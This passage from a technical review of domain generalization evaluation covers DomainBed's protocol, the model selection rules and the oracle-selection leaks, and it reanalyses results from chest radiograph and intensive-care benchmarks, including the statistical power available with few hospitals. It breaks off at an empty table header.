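The procedure is the same in both. The researchers hold out one domain and train on the others, repeating this for every domain. For each algorithm and each held-out domain, they draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the penalty weight. For IRM and V-REx, the penalty weight ranges from 0.1 to 100,000. They run the entire study three times, with new settings, initial weights and data splits each time, because repeating only the final training run would not show whether an algorithm won because its random search happened to find good settings.

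Every algorithm also uses the same network. For the photographs and drawings, this is ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Ordinary training scored 3.7 points higher on average with ResNet-50 than with the smaller ResNet-18 that some earlier papers used. A new algorithm tested on ResNet-50 would therefore look better than an old baseline tested on ResNet-18, even if the algorithm added nothing to ordinary training.

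Giving each algorithm 20 trials is not quite equal treatment. Ordinary training has only a few settings to tune, while DANN has at least eight more for its domain classifier and penalty, so 20 random draws cover its possible settings more thinly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz partly answer this objection by reporting that more than 20 trials did not improve their results significantly.

### Three rules for choosing a model

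The search leaves 20 candidate models for each algorithm, and a model selection rule picks one. DomainBed applies three such rules to the same candidates.

Training-domain validation sets aside a fifth of the data from each training domain, combines these portions, and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the combined set. This makes sense if cases in the new domain resemble those in the training domains.

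Leave-one-domain-out validation withholds each training domain in turn, trains on the rest, and averages the accuracy on the withheld domains. Researchers then retrain on all the training domains with the settings that did best. This method assumes that the training domains and the new one come from the same wider population of domains. It resembles the real task more closely, but each trial model learns from one domain fewer than the final model. With only two training hospitals, each trial model would learn from a single hospital. CORAL and V-REx need at least two domains to compare, so this method could not tune their penalty weights.

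Test-domain validation, also called oracle selection, picks the model that does best on data from the held-out domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it for comparison but say it is not a valid way to run a benchmark. When they use it, they evaluate each candidate on that data only once, at the end of training.

These are the average accuracies of ordinary training and the main competing algorithms over the seven datasets in the 2021 version. SagNet randomizes the style of the training images.

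| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| SagNet | 67.2 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| Mixup | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.7 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| DANN | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| C-DANN | 65.6 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| V-REx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| GroupDRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
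| MMD | 63.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever validation rule they used. But in their table, CORAL leads by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. That lead is not statistically significant by their test, and it was only 0.1 points in the paper's first version. The largest part of it comes from Terra Incognita, where ordinary training scored 46.2% in the first version and 41.4% in the second. A baseline that can move by nearly five points between two runs of a study, perhaps with some changes to the code, is unreliable for judging differences of one or two points.

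CORAL has the highest average under all three rules, and on Office-Home it beats ordinary training by 2.0 to 2.8 points under each. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz advise practitioners to use either ordinary training or CORAL. Other algorithms can score much lower than ordinary training. On DomainNet, with training-domain validation, GroupDRO scored 33.3% and ordinary training scored 40.9%.

Choosing models by training-domain validation also gave better results than leave-one-domain-out validation, by 3.4 points for ordinary training. About 60% of that difference comes from Colored MNIST, which has only three domains. With one held out for testing and another for validation, each trial model was trained on just one.

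### Why the held-out hospital cannot help choose

The earlier film marker example shows what oracle selection contributes. Suppose the search has produced one model that follows the marker and another that follows the true sign of disease. On validation patients from hospitals A and B, the marker model is right 85% of the time and the sign model 75%, so a developer using training-domain validation would choose the marker model. Leave-one-domain-out validation would lead to the same choice, because the marker model is right 80% of the time at B and 90% at A, which also averages 85%. The developer would choose the sign model only with data from hospital C, where the marker is right for 10% of patients.

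Colored MNIST follows this pattern closely. In the first version of the DomainBed study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report these accuracies in the environment where the link between colour and label reverses:

| Rule for choosing settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Test-domain (oracle) | 30.0% | 65.2% |

IRM's search produced a model that made little use of colour and ordinary training's search did not, so the algorithms do differ. But finding that model required labelled data from the reversed environment, and a developer with such data could have trained on it. Averaged over all three environments, IRM's lead was 11.7 points with oracle selection and disappeared without it.

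Oracle selection, which tunes an algorithm on the test domain, can also create a lead between identical algorithms. In the 2021 results, ordinary training scored 68.7% when tuned on the test domain and 66.6% when tuned on the training domains. If a paper used oracle selection for its new algorithm but not for its baseline, it would report a gain of 2.1 points even if both algorithms were ordinary training. That is more than any of the thirteen other algorithms gained under equal conditions. On Terra Incognita, the false gain would be 6.9 points.

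Tuning on some of the held-out hospital's patients gives an algorithm an advantage even when it is tested on different patients, because the settings are chosen to suit that hospital. DomainBed uses separate images for tuning and testing, and oracle selection, which tunes on the held-out domain, still helps. Data from the held-out hospital must not be used for any other decision either, including when to stop training, how to process the images, which network to use and which algorithm to report.

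Some of these leaks are hard to see. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers can use test data to narrow the range of settings, then follow the DomainBed procedure exactly. They recommend testing each trained model on several held-out domains at once, because it is harder to find one set of settings that fits them all. In one experiment with photographs grouped by background, choosing on the test data raised accuracy by 1.26 points with one test domain and by 0.72 points with three.

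### What later benchmarks have added

Researchers still use the DomainBed procedure. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) follows it, using 20 combinations of settings and three seeds, and selects models without test labels. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) similarly standardizes its comparison of nine methods for data that combine several types of input.

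Baseline scores copied from other papers remain a problem. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists published scores on Terra Incognita next to scores from its own reruns of the methods. IB-ERM, which is ordinary training with a limit on the information in the features, had a published score of 56.4%, compared with 46.1% for ordinary training. In the reruns, the scores were 50.3% and 49.0%, so IB-ERM's lead fell from 10.3 points to 1.3. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting its own results for DomainBed's ordinary training instead of copying published scores.

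*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three DomainBed datasets, with the main part of the network frozen so that differences between methods come from the training objective. This is reasonable, but it weakens the baseline. Ordinary training scores 62.2% on PACS in this set-up and 85.5% in DomainBed. The gains may not hold when every method trains the whole network, as a hospital's developers would normally do.

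The baseline can also improve. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes ERM++, a version of ordinary training by Teterwak and colleagues that warms up the classifier first, controls the fine-tuning and averages the network's weights. Giving only the new algorithm such refinements is unfair for the same reason as giving only that algorithm a bigger network.

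Yu and colleagues question whether DomainBed measures learning from the training domains at all. They compared training the whole ResNet-50 network with training only its last layer, which leaves the features learned from ImageNet unchanged. On Office-Home, training only the last layer scored 67.9%, while training the whole network scored 65.5%. Much of the score therefore seems to reflect what the network had already learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs, some of which resemble the test images. When they started from a network pretrained on unlabelled images, training only the last layer scored 43.4% and training the whole network scored 57.3%. They also re-evaluated ten algorithms under a revised procedure, and the rankings changed.

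The same leak can happen with hospitals. Many public chest datasets are often used for pretraining, and a hospital is not really held out if the starting network was pretrained on its films. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites a similar finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who traced much of the apparent success of large pretrained models on unseen domains to contaminated data.

The selection rule is also disputed. Oracle selection does so much better that a better rule might reveal an advantage for domain generalization algorithms. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, designed a new rule for ordinary supervised training but found no clear gain over plain pooled validation. The rule takes the 16 best of 64 combinations of settings by pooled validation, then picks the one with the best and steadiest accuracy when each training domain is left out in turn.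 Zaveri developed it on two datasets and tested it unchanged on 14 domains from two others. All 14 of its choices had looked steadier on the training domains than the choices they replaced, but it beat pooled validation on five test domains and lost on nine. The average gain, with equal weight for the two test datasets, was 0.10 percentage points (95% interval −0.69 to 0.96).

This result covers one rule and one type of network, and Zaveri doesn't claim that the two rules are equivalent. But it suggests that differences between the available domains may be a poor guide to the next one. Zhang and colleagues instead try reserving one whole hospital for choosing settings. That leaves one fewer hospital for training, and its benefit in artificial tests depends on how closely the reserved hospital resembles the new one.

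### Is there a gap to close?

Two algorithms may tie at a held-out hospital because neither reduces the drop in performance caused by training at other hospitals, or because there was no drop. To distinguish these cases, Zhang and colleagues train two reference models. OracleID uses ordinary training on the held-out hospital's own training patients, while OracleMerged uses the pooled training patients of every hospital, including the held-out one. The gap between these models' scores and that of ordinary training without the held-out hospital estimates how much performance a better algorithm could recover.

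In Zech and colleagues' pneumonia results, training on NIH films instead of Mount Sinai's own lowered AUROC at Mount Sinai by 0.107. Training on Mount Sinai's films instead of NIH's own lowered AUROC at NIH by only 0.033, so even a perfect algorithm could hardly have gained more than that there. Indiana had too few positive films to train a useful reference model, so nobody can say how much of its shortfall was avoidable.

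Zhang and colleagues call the reference models an informal upper bound. A reference model can learn shortcuts that work only at its own hospital, so a model that correctly ignores them may never reach its score. But at a small hospital, the reference may be weak because it has little data, and a model trained on many more patients elsewhere could beat it. The reference also needs the same network and tuning effort as the other models, or the gap between their scores will partly reflect those differences.

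### Rotating the hospital and repeating the run

The choice of held-out hospital can decide the result. On Terra Incognita, with training-domain validation, Mixup beat ordinary training by 1.8 points on average. These are the differences at each camera location, calculated from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results:

| Held-out location | Mixup minus ordinary training |
|---|---|
| L100 | +9.8 |
| L38 | +0.1 |
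| L43 | −1.0 |
| L46 | −1.8 |

A study that held out only L100 would have reported a large success, while one that held out only L46 would have reported a failure. A study should therefore hold out each hospital in turn, choose the settings afresh each time, and report every result as well as the average. *DGSAM* (2025) reports the usual DomainBed average along with the standard deviation across test domains, which at least shows whether a gain is widespread.

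Ordinary training's score at L100 also had a standard error of 4.4 points over the three repetitions, so much of Mixup's lead there may be luck. Zaveri trained each chosen model with five random seeds. In 11 of the 14 test domains, which of the two rules did better depended on the seed, so a comparison using one seed would have picked a nearly arbitrary winner there.

Benchmarks also make many comparisons at once. Zhang and colleagues test seven algorithms against ordinary training, which would make 28 comparisons across four held-out hospitals. Even if none of the algorithms differed from ordinary training, a 5% significance threshold would produce 1.4 false positives on average. Researchers can name one algorithm and one comparison in advance, or use a stricter threshold. The simplest correction divides 5% by the 28 comparisons, giving about 0.18%. Researchers can also confirm the winner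 on domains not used to pick it, as Zaveri did.

### Why a few hospitals give little power

Chest radiograph datasets often have more than 100,000 films, so a comparison on several of them can be very precise about those particular hospitals. But a claim that an algorithm helps at new hospitals in general is about a population of hospitals, so a comparison on four hospitals has a sample size of four for that claim, regardless of how many films it includes.

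Let *d* be an algorithm's gain in AUROC over ordinary training at one hospital. Suppose the true gain varies between hospitals with standard deviation *τ*, and that limited patients and random seeds add an error of size *s* to each measurement. If the hospitals were independent, the standard error of the average gain over *H* of them would be:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar d)=\sqrt{\frac{\tau^{2}+s^{2}}{H}}$$

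More patients and more seeds reduce *s*, the error in each hospital's measured difference, but only more hospitals reduce the contribution of *τ*, the standard deviation of the true difference across hospitals. If *τ* is 0.02 and there are four hospitals, the standard error of the average difference is at least 0.01, however many patients each hospital has. At that minimum, the 95% interval extends about 0.032 on either side of the average, because the spread has to be estimated from only four values. If the algorithm truly raised AUROC by 0.01 on average, such a study would detect it about one time in nine. Detecting it four times out of five would take roughly 34 hospitals.

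The value of 0.02 is only an illustration, but variation of about that size is plausible. Zaveri measured effects in balanced accuracy, not AUROC, and they ranged from a loss of 4.3 points in one domain to a gain of 2.7 in another.

Counting wins is also weak evidence when there are few hospitals. If an algorithm and ordinary training were equally good, the probability of one beating the other at all four hospitals would be 2 × (1/2)<sup>4</sup>, or 0.125. Getting below 0.05 takes six wins out of six, or nine out of nine after correcting for comparisons with seven algorithms. These figures are optimistic because they treat the results as independent, which they are not when the hospitals take turns being held out.

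Papers often give confidence intervals calculated by resampling patients, and these can be narrow. They show whether one trained model ranks patients at the tested hospital better than another model does. With enough films, a difference of 0.003 at one hospital can be statistically significant and still provide almost no evidence about which model would do better at another hospital.

Low power also limits what negative results can show. A benchmark with four hospitals can show that an algorithm failed to deliver a large, consistent improvement, and it can refute a claim that the algorithm helps everywhere. But in the example above, an average difference of zero would still be compatible with a true gain of 0.03, which some hospitals would find worthwhile, or with an equal loss.

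## What happened on chest radiographs?

The main comparison of domain generalization algorithms on chest radiographs has only one held-out hospital. Zhang and colleagues trained models on radiographs from Boston and Stanford and tested them on radiographs from Alicante, Spain. They compared eight algorithms: ordinary training, GroupDRO, IRM, V-REx, RVP, IGA, CORAL and MLDG. Averaged over eight diagnostic labels, none of the other seven beat ordinary training when the researchers chose the settings on the training hospitals. CORAL scored higher on pneumonia alone, but ordinary training's score varied so much between repeats that CORAL's lead could be due to chance.

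### The four datasets

| Dataset | Location | Role | Frontal films | Pneumonia | Effusion | No finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | Training | 249,995 | 7.4% | 23.6% | 33.3% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | Training | 191,229 | 2.5% | 40.3% | 8.9% |
| Chest-Xray8 | Bethesda | Validation | 112,120 | 1.3% | 11.9% | 53.8% |
| PadChest | Alicante | Test | 99,934 | 4.9% | 6.0% | 36.2% |

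Chest-Xray8, which many papers call ChestX-ray14, is the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues used. An effusion is fluid around the lung. Zhang and colleagues held out PadChest because it is the only one of the four collections from outside the United States and an earlier study had found that models transferred worst to it. Its patients are also older, with about 23% aged 80 or over, compared with 7% in MIMIC-CXR and 1% in the NIH data.

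Zhang and colleagues dropped side-view films to avoid extra confounding but kept frontal films with the beam entering from either the front or the back. Their models could therefore use beam direction as a shortcut. Rafferty and Rajan used the same four datasets but kept only films with the beam entering from the back, because beam direction is a known source of differences between datasets.

Every algorithm trained the same network, DenseNet-121, starting from ImageNet weights. In one task, the network predicted eight labels at once: pneumonia, effusion, pneumothorax, an enlarged heart, collapsed lung tissue, consolidation, edema and "no finding". The score was the average AUROC across the eight labels. In the other task, the network predicted only pneumonia.

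For each algorithm, Zhang and colleagues tried ten random combinations of settings, each with a new data split and new initial weights, and kept the model with the best validation AUROC. They repeated this search five times. They selected the best model in two ways, once using validation patients from Boston and Stanford and once using the NIH films, and didn't use PadChest for either selection.

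### The scores at PadChest

These are the mean AUROCs over the five repeats, with standard deviations:

| Method | Eight labels, chosen on training hospitals | Eight labels, chosen on NIH | Pneumonia, chosen on training hospitals | Pneumonia, chosen on NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.862 ± 0.007 | 0.845 ± 0.014 | 0.718 ± 0.053 | 0.697 ± 0.046 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 ± 0.004 | 0.860 ± 0.009 | 0.725 ± 0.048 | 0.730 ± 0.034 |
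| IRM | 0.857 ± 0.019 | 0.846 ± 0.011 | 0.711 ± 0.076 | 0.693 ± 0.029 |
| V-REx | 0.846 ± 0.006 | 0.844 ± 0.012 | 0.719 ± 0.029 | 0.712 ± 0.034 |
| RVP | 0.847 ± 0.019 | 0.838 ± 0.015 | 0.727 ± 0.026 | 0.725 ± 0.051 |
| IGA | 0.794 ± 0.028 | 0.780 ± 0.015 | 0.639 ± 0.051 | 0.643 ± 0.055 |
| CORAL | 0.855 ± 0.010 | 0.850 ± 0.009 | 0.756 ± 0.007 | 0.735 ± 0.017 |
| MLDG | 0.803 ± 0.009 | 0.805 ± 0.023 | 0.600 ± 0.035 | 0.578 ± 0.039 |
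| Same-site reference model | 0.894 ± 0.006 | 0.894 ± 0.006 | 0.841 ± 0.022 | 0.841 ± 0.022 |

Ordinary training ranks first of eight in the first column, fourth in the second and fifth in both pneumonia columns. Zhang and colleagues correctly conclude that no algorithm consistently beats it, but the table doesn't show that ordinary training is the best choice. IGA and MLDG score well below ordinary training in all four columns.

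GroupDRO leads in the second column (0.860 against 0.845) mostly because changing the selection rule lowered ordinary training's score by 0.017. The change raised GroupDRO's score by only 0.004. Ordinary training with settings chosen on the training hospitals scored 0.862, slightly above GroupDRO's best.

Selecting models on the NIH films lowered 12 of the 16 scores, though mostly by amounts within the noise. This is disappointing because effusions and normal films are about as common in the NIH data as in PadChest, or at least closer to it than in the Stanford data. The comparison also favors this selection rule, because the other rule would have left the NIH films free for training, and the researchers didn't train on them.

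### How much of the gap did each algorithm close?

The same-site reference model learned from PadChest's own training films. Ordinary training on the two American hospitals scored 0.032 below it on the eight labels and 0.123 below it on pneumonia, so there was room for an algorithm to help. The share of the gap that an algorithm closes is

$$\frac{\text{algorithm}-\text{ordinary training}}{\text{same-site model}-\text{ordinary training}}$$

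A negative share means that the algorithm widened the gap. Applied to the means above, the formula gives:

| Method | Eight labels, chosen on training hospitals | Eight labels, chosen on NIH | Pneumonia, chosen on training hospitals | Pneumonia, chosen on NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | −19% | 31% | 6% | 23% |
| IRM | −16% | 2% | −6% | −3% |
| V-REx | −50% | −2% | 1% | 10% |
| RVP | −47% | −14% | 7% | 19% |
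| IGA | −213% | −133% | −64% | −38% |
| CORAL | −22% | 10% | 31% | 26% |
| MLDG | −184% | −82% | −96% | −83% |

No algorithm closed as much as a third of the gap in any column. The largest AUROC improvement was CORAL's on pneumonia, where CORAL still scored 0.085 below the same-site model.

Part of the pneumonia gap may be impossible to close without data from Alicante. Zhang and colleagues' second reference model, trained on the pooled films of all the hospitals, scored 0.900 on the eight labels, slightly above the same-site model. On pneumonia, however, it scored only 0.812, while the same-site model scored 0.841. Adding several hundred thousand films from elsewhere seems to have made the pneumonia model worse, possibly because "pneumonia" means something different in the PadChest labels. Radiologists there perhaps use the word more or less readily, and an algorithm trained only on American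 films cannot learn a Spanish labelling habit. The same-site model may also have learned shortcuts that work only at PadChest.

CORAL's results also fit the earlier objection that feature matching works badly when prevalence differs between the training hospitals. Pneumonia rates in Boston and Stanford differ by 5 percentage points, but effusion rates differ by 17 and "no finding" rates by 24. CORAL helped on pneumonia but did slightly worse than ordinary training on the eight labels, at least with model selection on the training hospitals. However, two tasks at one hospital are far too few to test this explanation.

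### What five repeats can support

On pneumonia, ordinary training averaged 0.718 (standard deviation 0.053) and CORAL averaged 0.756 (standard deviation 0.007). Treating the five repeats as independent gives a 95% interval for CORAL's lead of about −0.03 to 0.10, so CORAL might have widened the gap to the same-site model by a fifth or closed most of it. GroupDRO's lead of 0.015 on the eight labels has an interval of about −0.003 to 0.033, which also includes zero.

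The alternative scored higher than ordinary training in 11 of the 28 comparisons, but by the same calculation, none of those 11 differences is significant at the 5% level. MLDG is significantly worse than ordinary training in all four columns, and IGA is significantly worse in three.

Most of the variation on pneumonia must come from training and from the search for settings. PadChest has about 4,900 films labelled with pneumonia, and even if the researchers tested on only a fifth of them, the random choice of patients would shift the AUROC by only about 0.01. *From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) similarly reports that the scores of chest models fine-tuned with different random seeds varied notably more on datasets from other sites than on their source dataset. The number of repeats that is enough for a test at the training hospital can therefore be too small for a test at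 a new one. To estimate CORAL's lead on pneumonia to within 0.02 either way, Zhang and colleagues would have needed about 30 repeats instead of five, or some 300 trained networks for each of the two methods.

CORAL's small standard deviation could be useful in itself, because a hospital installs one model and would rather have one that reliably scores 0.756 than one that might score 0.66 or 0.77. But CORAL was much steadier than ordinary training only on pneumonia, and its standard deviation there rose to 0.017 when the researchers chose models using NIH films. On the eight labels, ordinary training was slightly steadier when they chose models using data from the training hospitals.

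The eight-label results are more precise, so they put tighter limits on how much the algorithms could help. When models were selected on the training hospitals, the 95% intervals rule out a gain of more than about 0.003 for GroupDRO and 0.006 for CORAL, so neither would have closed more than about a fifth of the gap at PadChest. IRM's results varied more and are compatible with a gain of up to 0.018.

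### What one test hospital can support

Testing at one hospital gives no estimate of how much an algorithm's advantage varies between hospitals. If the standard deviation were 0.02, as in the earlier example, CORAL's lead of 0.038 at PadChest would be barely enough to indicate a positive average advantage across hospitals, even if it had been measured perfectly.

The number of training hospitals is also small. With only two, V-REx calculates its variance from two numbers, and none of the seven algorithms can detect a shortcut that works equally well in Boston and Stanford. Zhang and colleagues say that existing methods cannot learn a truly invariant model without real diversity among the training hospitals.

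Tetteh, Viviano and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Domain Balanced Sampling Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, rotated the same four datasets. In each of six arrangements, they trained a DenseNet-121 on two datasets, used a third for validation and tested on the fourth. They did not test any invariance penalty. Their proposal was to draw films from both training datasets at every step and add up the two losses, where the usual practice is to draw each batch at random from the pooled films. This is still ordinary training, with equal weight for each hospital. The scores are average AUROCs over four findings:

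| Training datasets | Test dataset | Random batches | Balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, CheXpert | PadChest | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| NIH, MIMIC-CXR | PadChest | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| CheXpert, PadChest | MIMIC-CXR | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| NIH, PadChest | CheXpert | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR | NIH | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| MIMIC-CXR, PadChest | NIH | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The averages are 0.82 and 0.86, a surprisingly large gain for such a small change. Tetteh and colleagues had already cut every dataset to 27,520 training films, so a random batch of 64 would usually contain between 28 and 36 from each hospital anyway. They also used one fixed learning rate without a search, and that rate may have suited the balanced version better. Their text reports averages over three seeds, but their results table lists a single seed for each arrangement, so it is unclear how many runs produced each number.

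The rotation still shows differences between hospitals. The gain from balancing ranged from nothing at MIMIC-CXR to 0.06 at CheXpert, so a study with one test dataset could have found either. Scores were far higher at PadChest than at NIH, although Zhang and colleagues had picked PadChest as the hardest target. *Mind the Gap* (2023), which held out each of five chest datasets, has the same order. A network trained on 60,000 MIMIC-CXR films had an average AUROC of 85.1% at PadChest, 77.6% at CheXpert and 75.0% at NIH. A low score can reflect poor labels as well as a change of hospital, so these figures don't show where an algorithm could help most. Showing that would require a same-site model for each rotation.

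The ranking of algorithms can also change with the held-out hospital. In *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020), which added an artificial shortcut to chest radiographs, IRM beat ordinary training when CheXpert was held out but remained susceptible to the shortcut when another dataset was held out.

### The missing adversarial methods

Zhang and colleagues included no adversarial method, although they adapted their code from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed, which included the adversarial method DANN. DANN's results on DomainBed's digits, photographs and drawings are weak evidence of how it would perform on chest radiographs.

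Few later studies fill this gap. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) compares DANN, IRM and a form of V-REx with ordinary training in a pneumonia experiment, but it mixes films from the same two hospitals in different proportions, so it has no held-out hospital. Zhang and colleagues criticized the experiment for this overlap. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested DANN and C-DANN on outside chest datasets, but they used them to hide patients' age, race or sex instead of their hospital. *MEDFAIR* (2022), which uses MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert as its two chest sites, also concerns fairness between groups of patients.

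Other adversarial studies examine adaptation, which uses films from the new site. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Feature Disentanglement And GCNs For Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that DANN outperformed MMD for transfer between NIH and CheXpert, and that all the adaptation methods beat a model transferred without adaptation. *Deploying deep learning models on unseen medical imaging using adversarial domain adaptation* covers 868,549 chest radiographs from four academic centres. Average AUROC fell from 78.1% on internal tests to 71.4% on external ones, and adaptation recovered about a quarter of the loss.

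The study that comes closest to testing a hospital adversary is small. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, first trained a ResNet-18 network on NIH and CheXpert films, without diagnoses, to give similar features to two altered copies of the same film. In one version, they added a hospital classifier with a gradient reversal layer, as in DANN. They then froze the network and used NIH labels to train a final pneumonia classifier.

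On the RSNA Pneumonia Detection Challenge dataset, the AUROC over three seeds was 0.780 ± 0.020 without the adversary and 0.724 ± 0.096 with it. On CheXpert's validation films, the AUROC was higher with the adversary (0.800 versus 0.731), but only eight of the 202 films showed pneumonia. Bouaziz and Chebouba treat the CheXpert result as a weak signal and conclude that the adversary doesn't reliably help.

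Several features of the design limit even that conclusion. The NIH training set had only 240 films with pneumonia. The researchers chose the adversary's weight partly by its score on the target data, a form of oracle selection that should have favoured the adversary. The organizers of the RSNA challenge took their films from the NIH collection and had radiologists relabel them, so the RSNA set doesn't represent a new hospital. The experiment compares two ways of pretraining on a familiar source, and it can't supply the results missing from Zhang and colleagues' table.

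### Later chest studies compare other things

Chest radiographs have no benchmark as large as the one in pathology, where Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues (2024) compared 30 algorithms on three tasks in 7,560 cross-validation runs (*Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology*). Most of the other comparisons on held-out chest datasets come from papers that introduce one new method, such as *Learning Invariant Feature Representation to Improve Generalization across Chest X-ray Datasets* (2020) and *Learning to Generalize towards Unseen Domains via a Content-Aware Style Invariant Model* (2023).

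Recent chest benchmarks use pretrained networks and vary the starting weights or the amount of fine-tuning instead of the training objective. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) trained models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on NIH and CheXpert films with seven shared labels. Weights from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, gave the best results on both outside datasets when the films were 512 pixels square. The starting weights and resolutions ranked in largely the same order at the outside hospitals as at the training hospital. If that held generally, a developer could choose between pretrained networks using only data from the training hospital.

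However, the ranking of models can change when the patients change. *From Adults to Children* (2026) tested chest radiograph models on children. RAD-DINO, which was pretrained on chest radiographs, kept an AUROC close to 80% whether the researchers trained only the last layer, part of the network or all of it. DINOv2 has the same architecture and size but was pretrained on general images, and its AUROC dropped much more when they trained only the last layer. Networks that scored similarly on adults sometimes scored differently on children.

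Neither study adds an invariance penalty such as CORAL or DANN to a network pretrained on chest radiographs. Zhang and colleagues started all their networks from ImageNet weights, so their results don't show whether such a penalty would help or harm a network already trained on chest radiographs from many hospitals.

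## What happened on intensive-care records?

No domain generalization algorithm consistently beat ordinary training in either of two comparisons on intensive-care records, as on chest radiographs. Zhang and colleagues held out one region of the United States, but ordinary training lost no accuracy there, so there was no loss for the algorithms to recover. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues held out whole databases from three countries, and ordinary training always scored below the same-site model. The algorithms narrowed that gap in some cases and widened it in many more.

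An intensive-care record consists largely of measurements taken over time, such as heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results. The shortcuts in these records often come from the way staff work. Rockenschaub and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose protocol for suspected sepsis (organ failure caused by an infection) calls for a particular set of tests. A model can learn to rely on those tests instead of the biology of sepsis, and it will then do worse at a hospital with a different protocol.

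### A held-out region with no gap

Zhang and colleagues used eICU, a public database of more than 200,000 admissions to over 200 American hospitals. Their models used the first 48 hours of data to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Of the 30,680 patients who met the study's criteria, 11.5% died. Every algorithm trained a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, which processes the measurements hour by hour and keeps a running summary of them.

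The domains were regions, each containing many hospitals. The paper's text lists the South as both a training region and the test region, but its tables give the training regions as the Midwest, West and Northeast, with 18,007 patients from 123 hospitals. The South supplied 10,827 test patients from 52 hospitals. Zhang and colleagues chose the South for testing because its demographics seemed the most distinct. African Americans made up 21% of its patients, compared with 8% or less elsewhere. Another 1,846 patients, from hospitals with no recorded region, formed the validation domain.

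The search for settings was the same as for the radiographs, with ten random combinations and five repeats. These are the mean AUROCs in the South, with standard deviations:

| Method | Chosen on training regions | Chosen on validation domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.879 ± 0.015 | 0.871 ± 0.020 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 ± 0.012 | 0.860 ± 0.014 |
| IRM | 0.870 ± 0.011 | 0.851 ± 0.018 |
| V-REx | 0.873 ± 0.018 | 0.865 ± 0.008 |
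| RVP | 0.866 ± 0.014 | 0.858 ± 0.021 |
| IGA | 0.873 ± 0.007 | 0.862 ± 0.015 |
| CORAL | 0.870 ± 0.020 | 0.857 ± 0.024 |
| MLDG | 0.876 ± 0.013 | 0.869 ± 0.018 |
| Same-site reference model | 0.852 ± 0.009 | 0.852 ± 0.009 |
| Reference model trained on all regions | 0.878 ± 0.010 | 0.878 ± 0.010 |

Ordinary training scored 0.027 higher than the same-site model, even though its training data included no Southern patients. The same-site model was trained on far fewer patients, which probably explains its lower score. The reference model trained on all regions did not have this shortage, but adding Southern patients to the training data did not raise its score above that of ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the South is probably not a meaningfully new domain for this task, and that it would be unfair to judge the algorithms by these results.

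A test without a gap can still show whether an algorithm makes performance worse. Ordinary training scored highest of the eight algorithms in both columns, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between repeats. Even IGA and MLDG, which did badly on the radiographs, scored within 0.01 of ordinary training.

The harm was clearer when Zhang and colleagues set the penalty weight themselves. For each method with an adjustable penalty, they raised the weight from a value so small that training was effectively ordinary to one that strongly enforced invariance. The near-ordinary settings gave the best results in the South, and strong penalties could lower AUROC significantly. A strong penalty can make a model discard features that vary between the training regions but still work in the new one.

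### Looking for hospitals that are truly different

Regions may be too coarse, since one region can contain both large teaching hospitals and small community ones. Spathis and Hyland (2022), in *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Multi-center Critical Care Data*, searched eICU for individual hospitals to which models transfer badly. They wanted to find a test on which domain generalization algorithms would have room to improve performance, but they did not test any of these algorithms.

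Spathis and Hyland used the same mortality task and kind of network as Zhang and colleagues, with 29,082 patients from the 127 hospitals that had at least 50 eligible stays. They left out each hospital in turn and trained on the other 126. They then subtracted the AUROC at the omitted hospital from the AUROC on new patients at the training hospitals. The fifth of hospitals with the worst results became candidates for testing and validation. Three had too few patients to evaluate, and Spathis and Hyland assigned 12 of the others to testing and eight to validation. The remaining 104 hospitals provided the training data.

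They then compared ordinary training with the two kinds of reference model. The same-site model learned from only 1,525 patients, while ordinary training used 17,962, so they also ran a version in which every model had about 1,500. They sampled within each hospital for this, so that no hospital dropped out entirely. The brackets give 95% intervals from resampling the test patients:

| Training data | All available patients | About 1,500 patients | About 1,500 patients, smaller network |
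|---|---|---|---|
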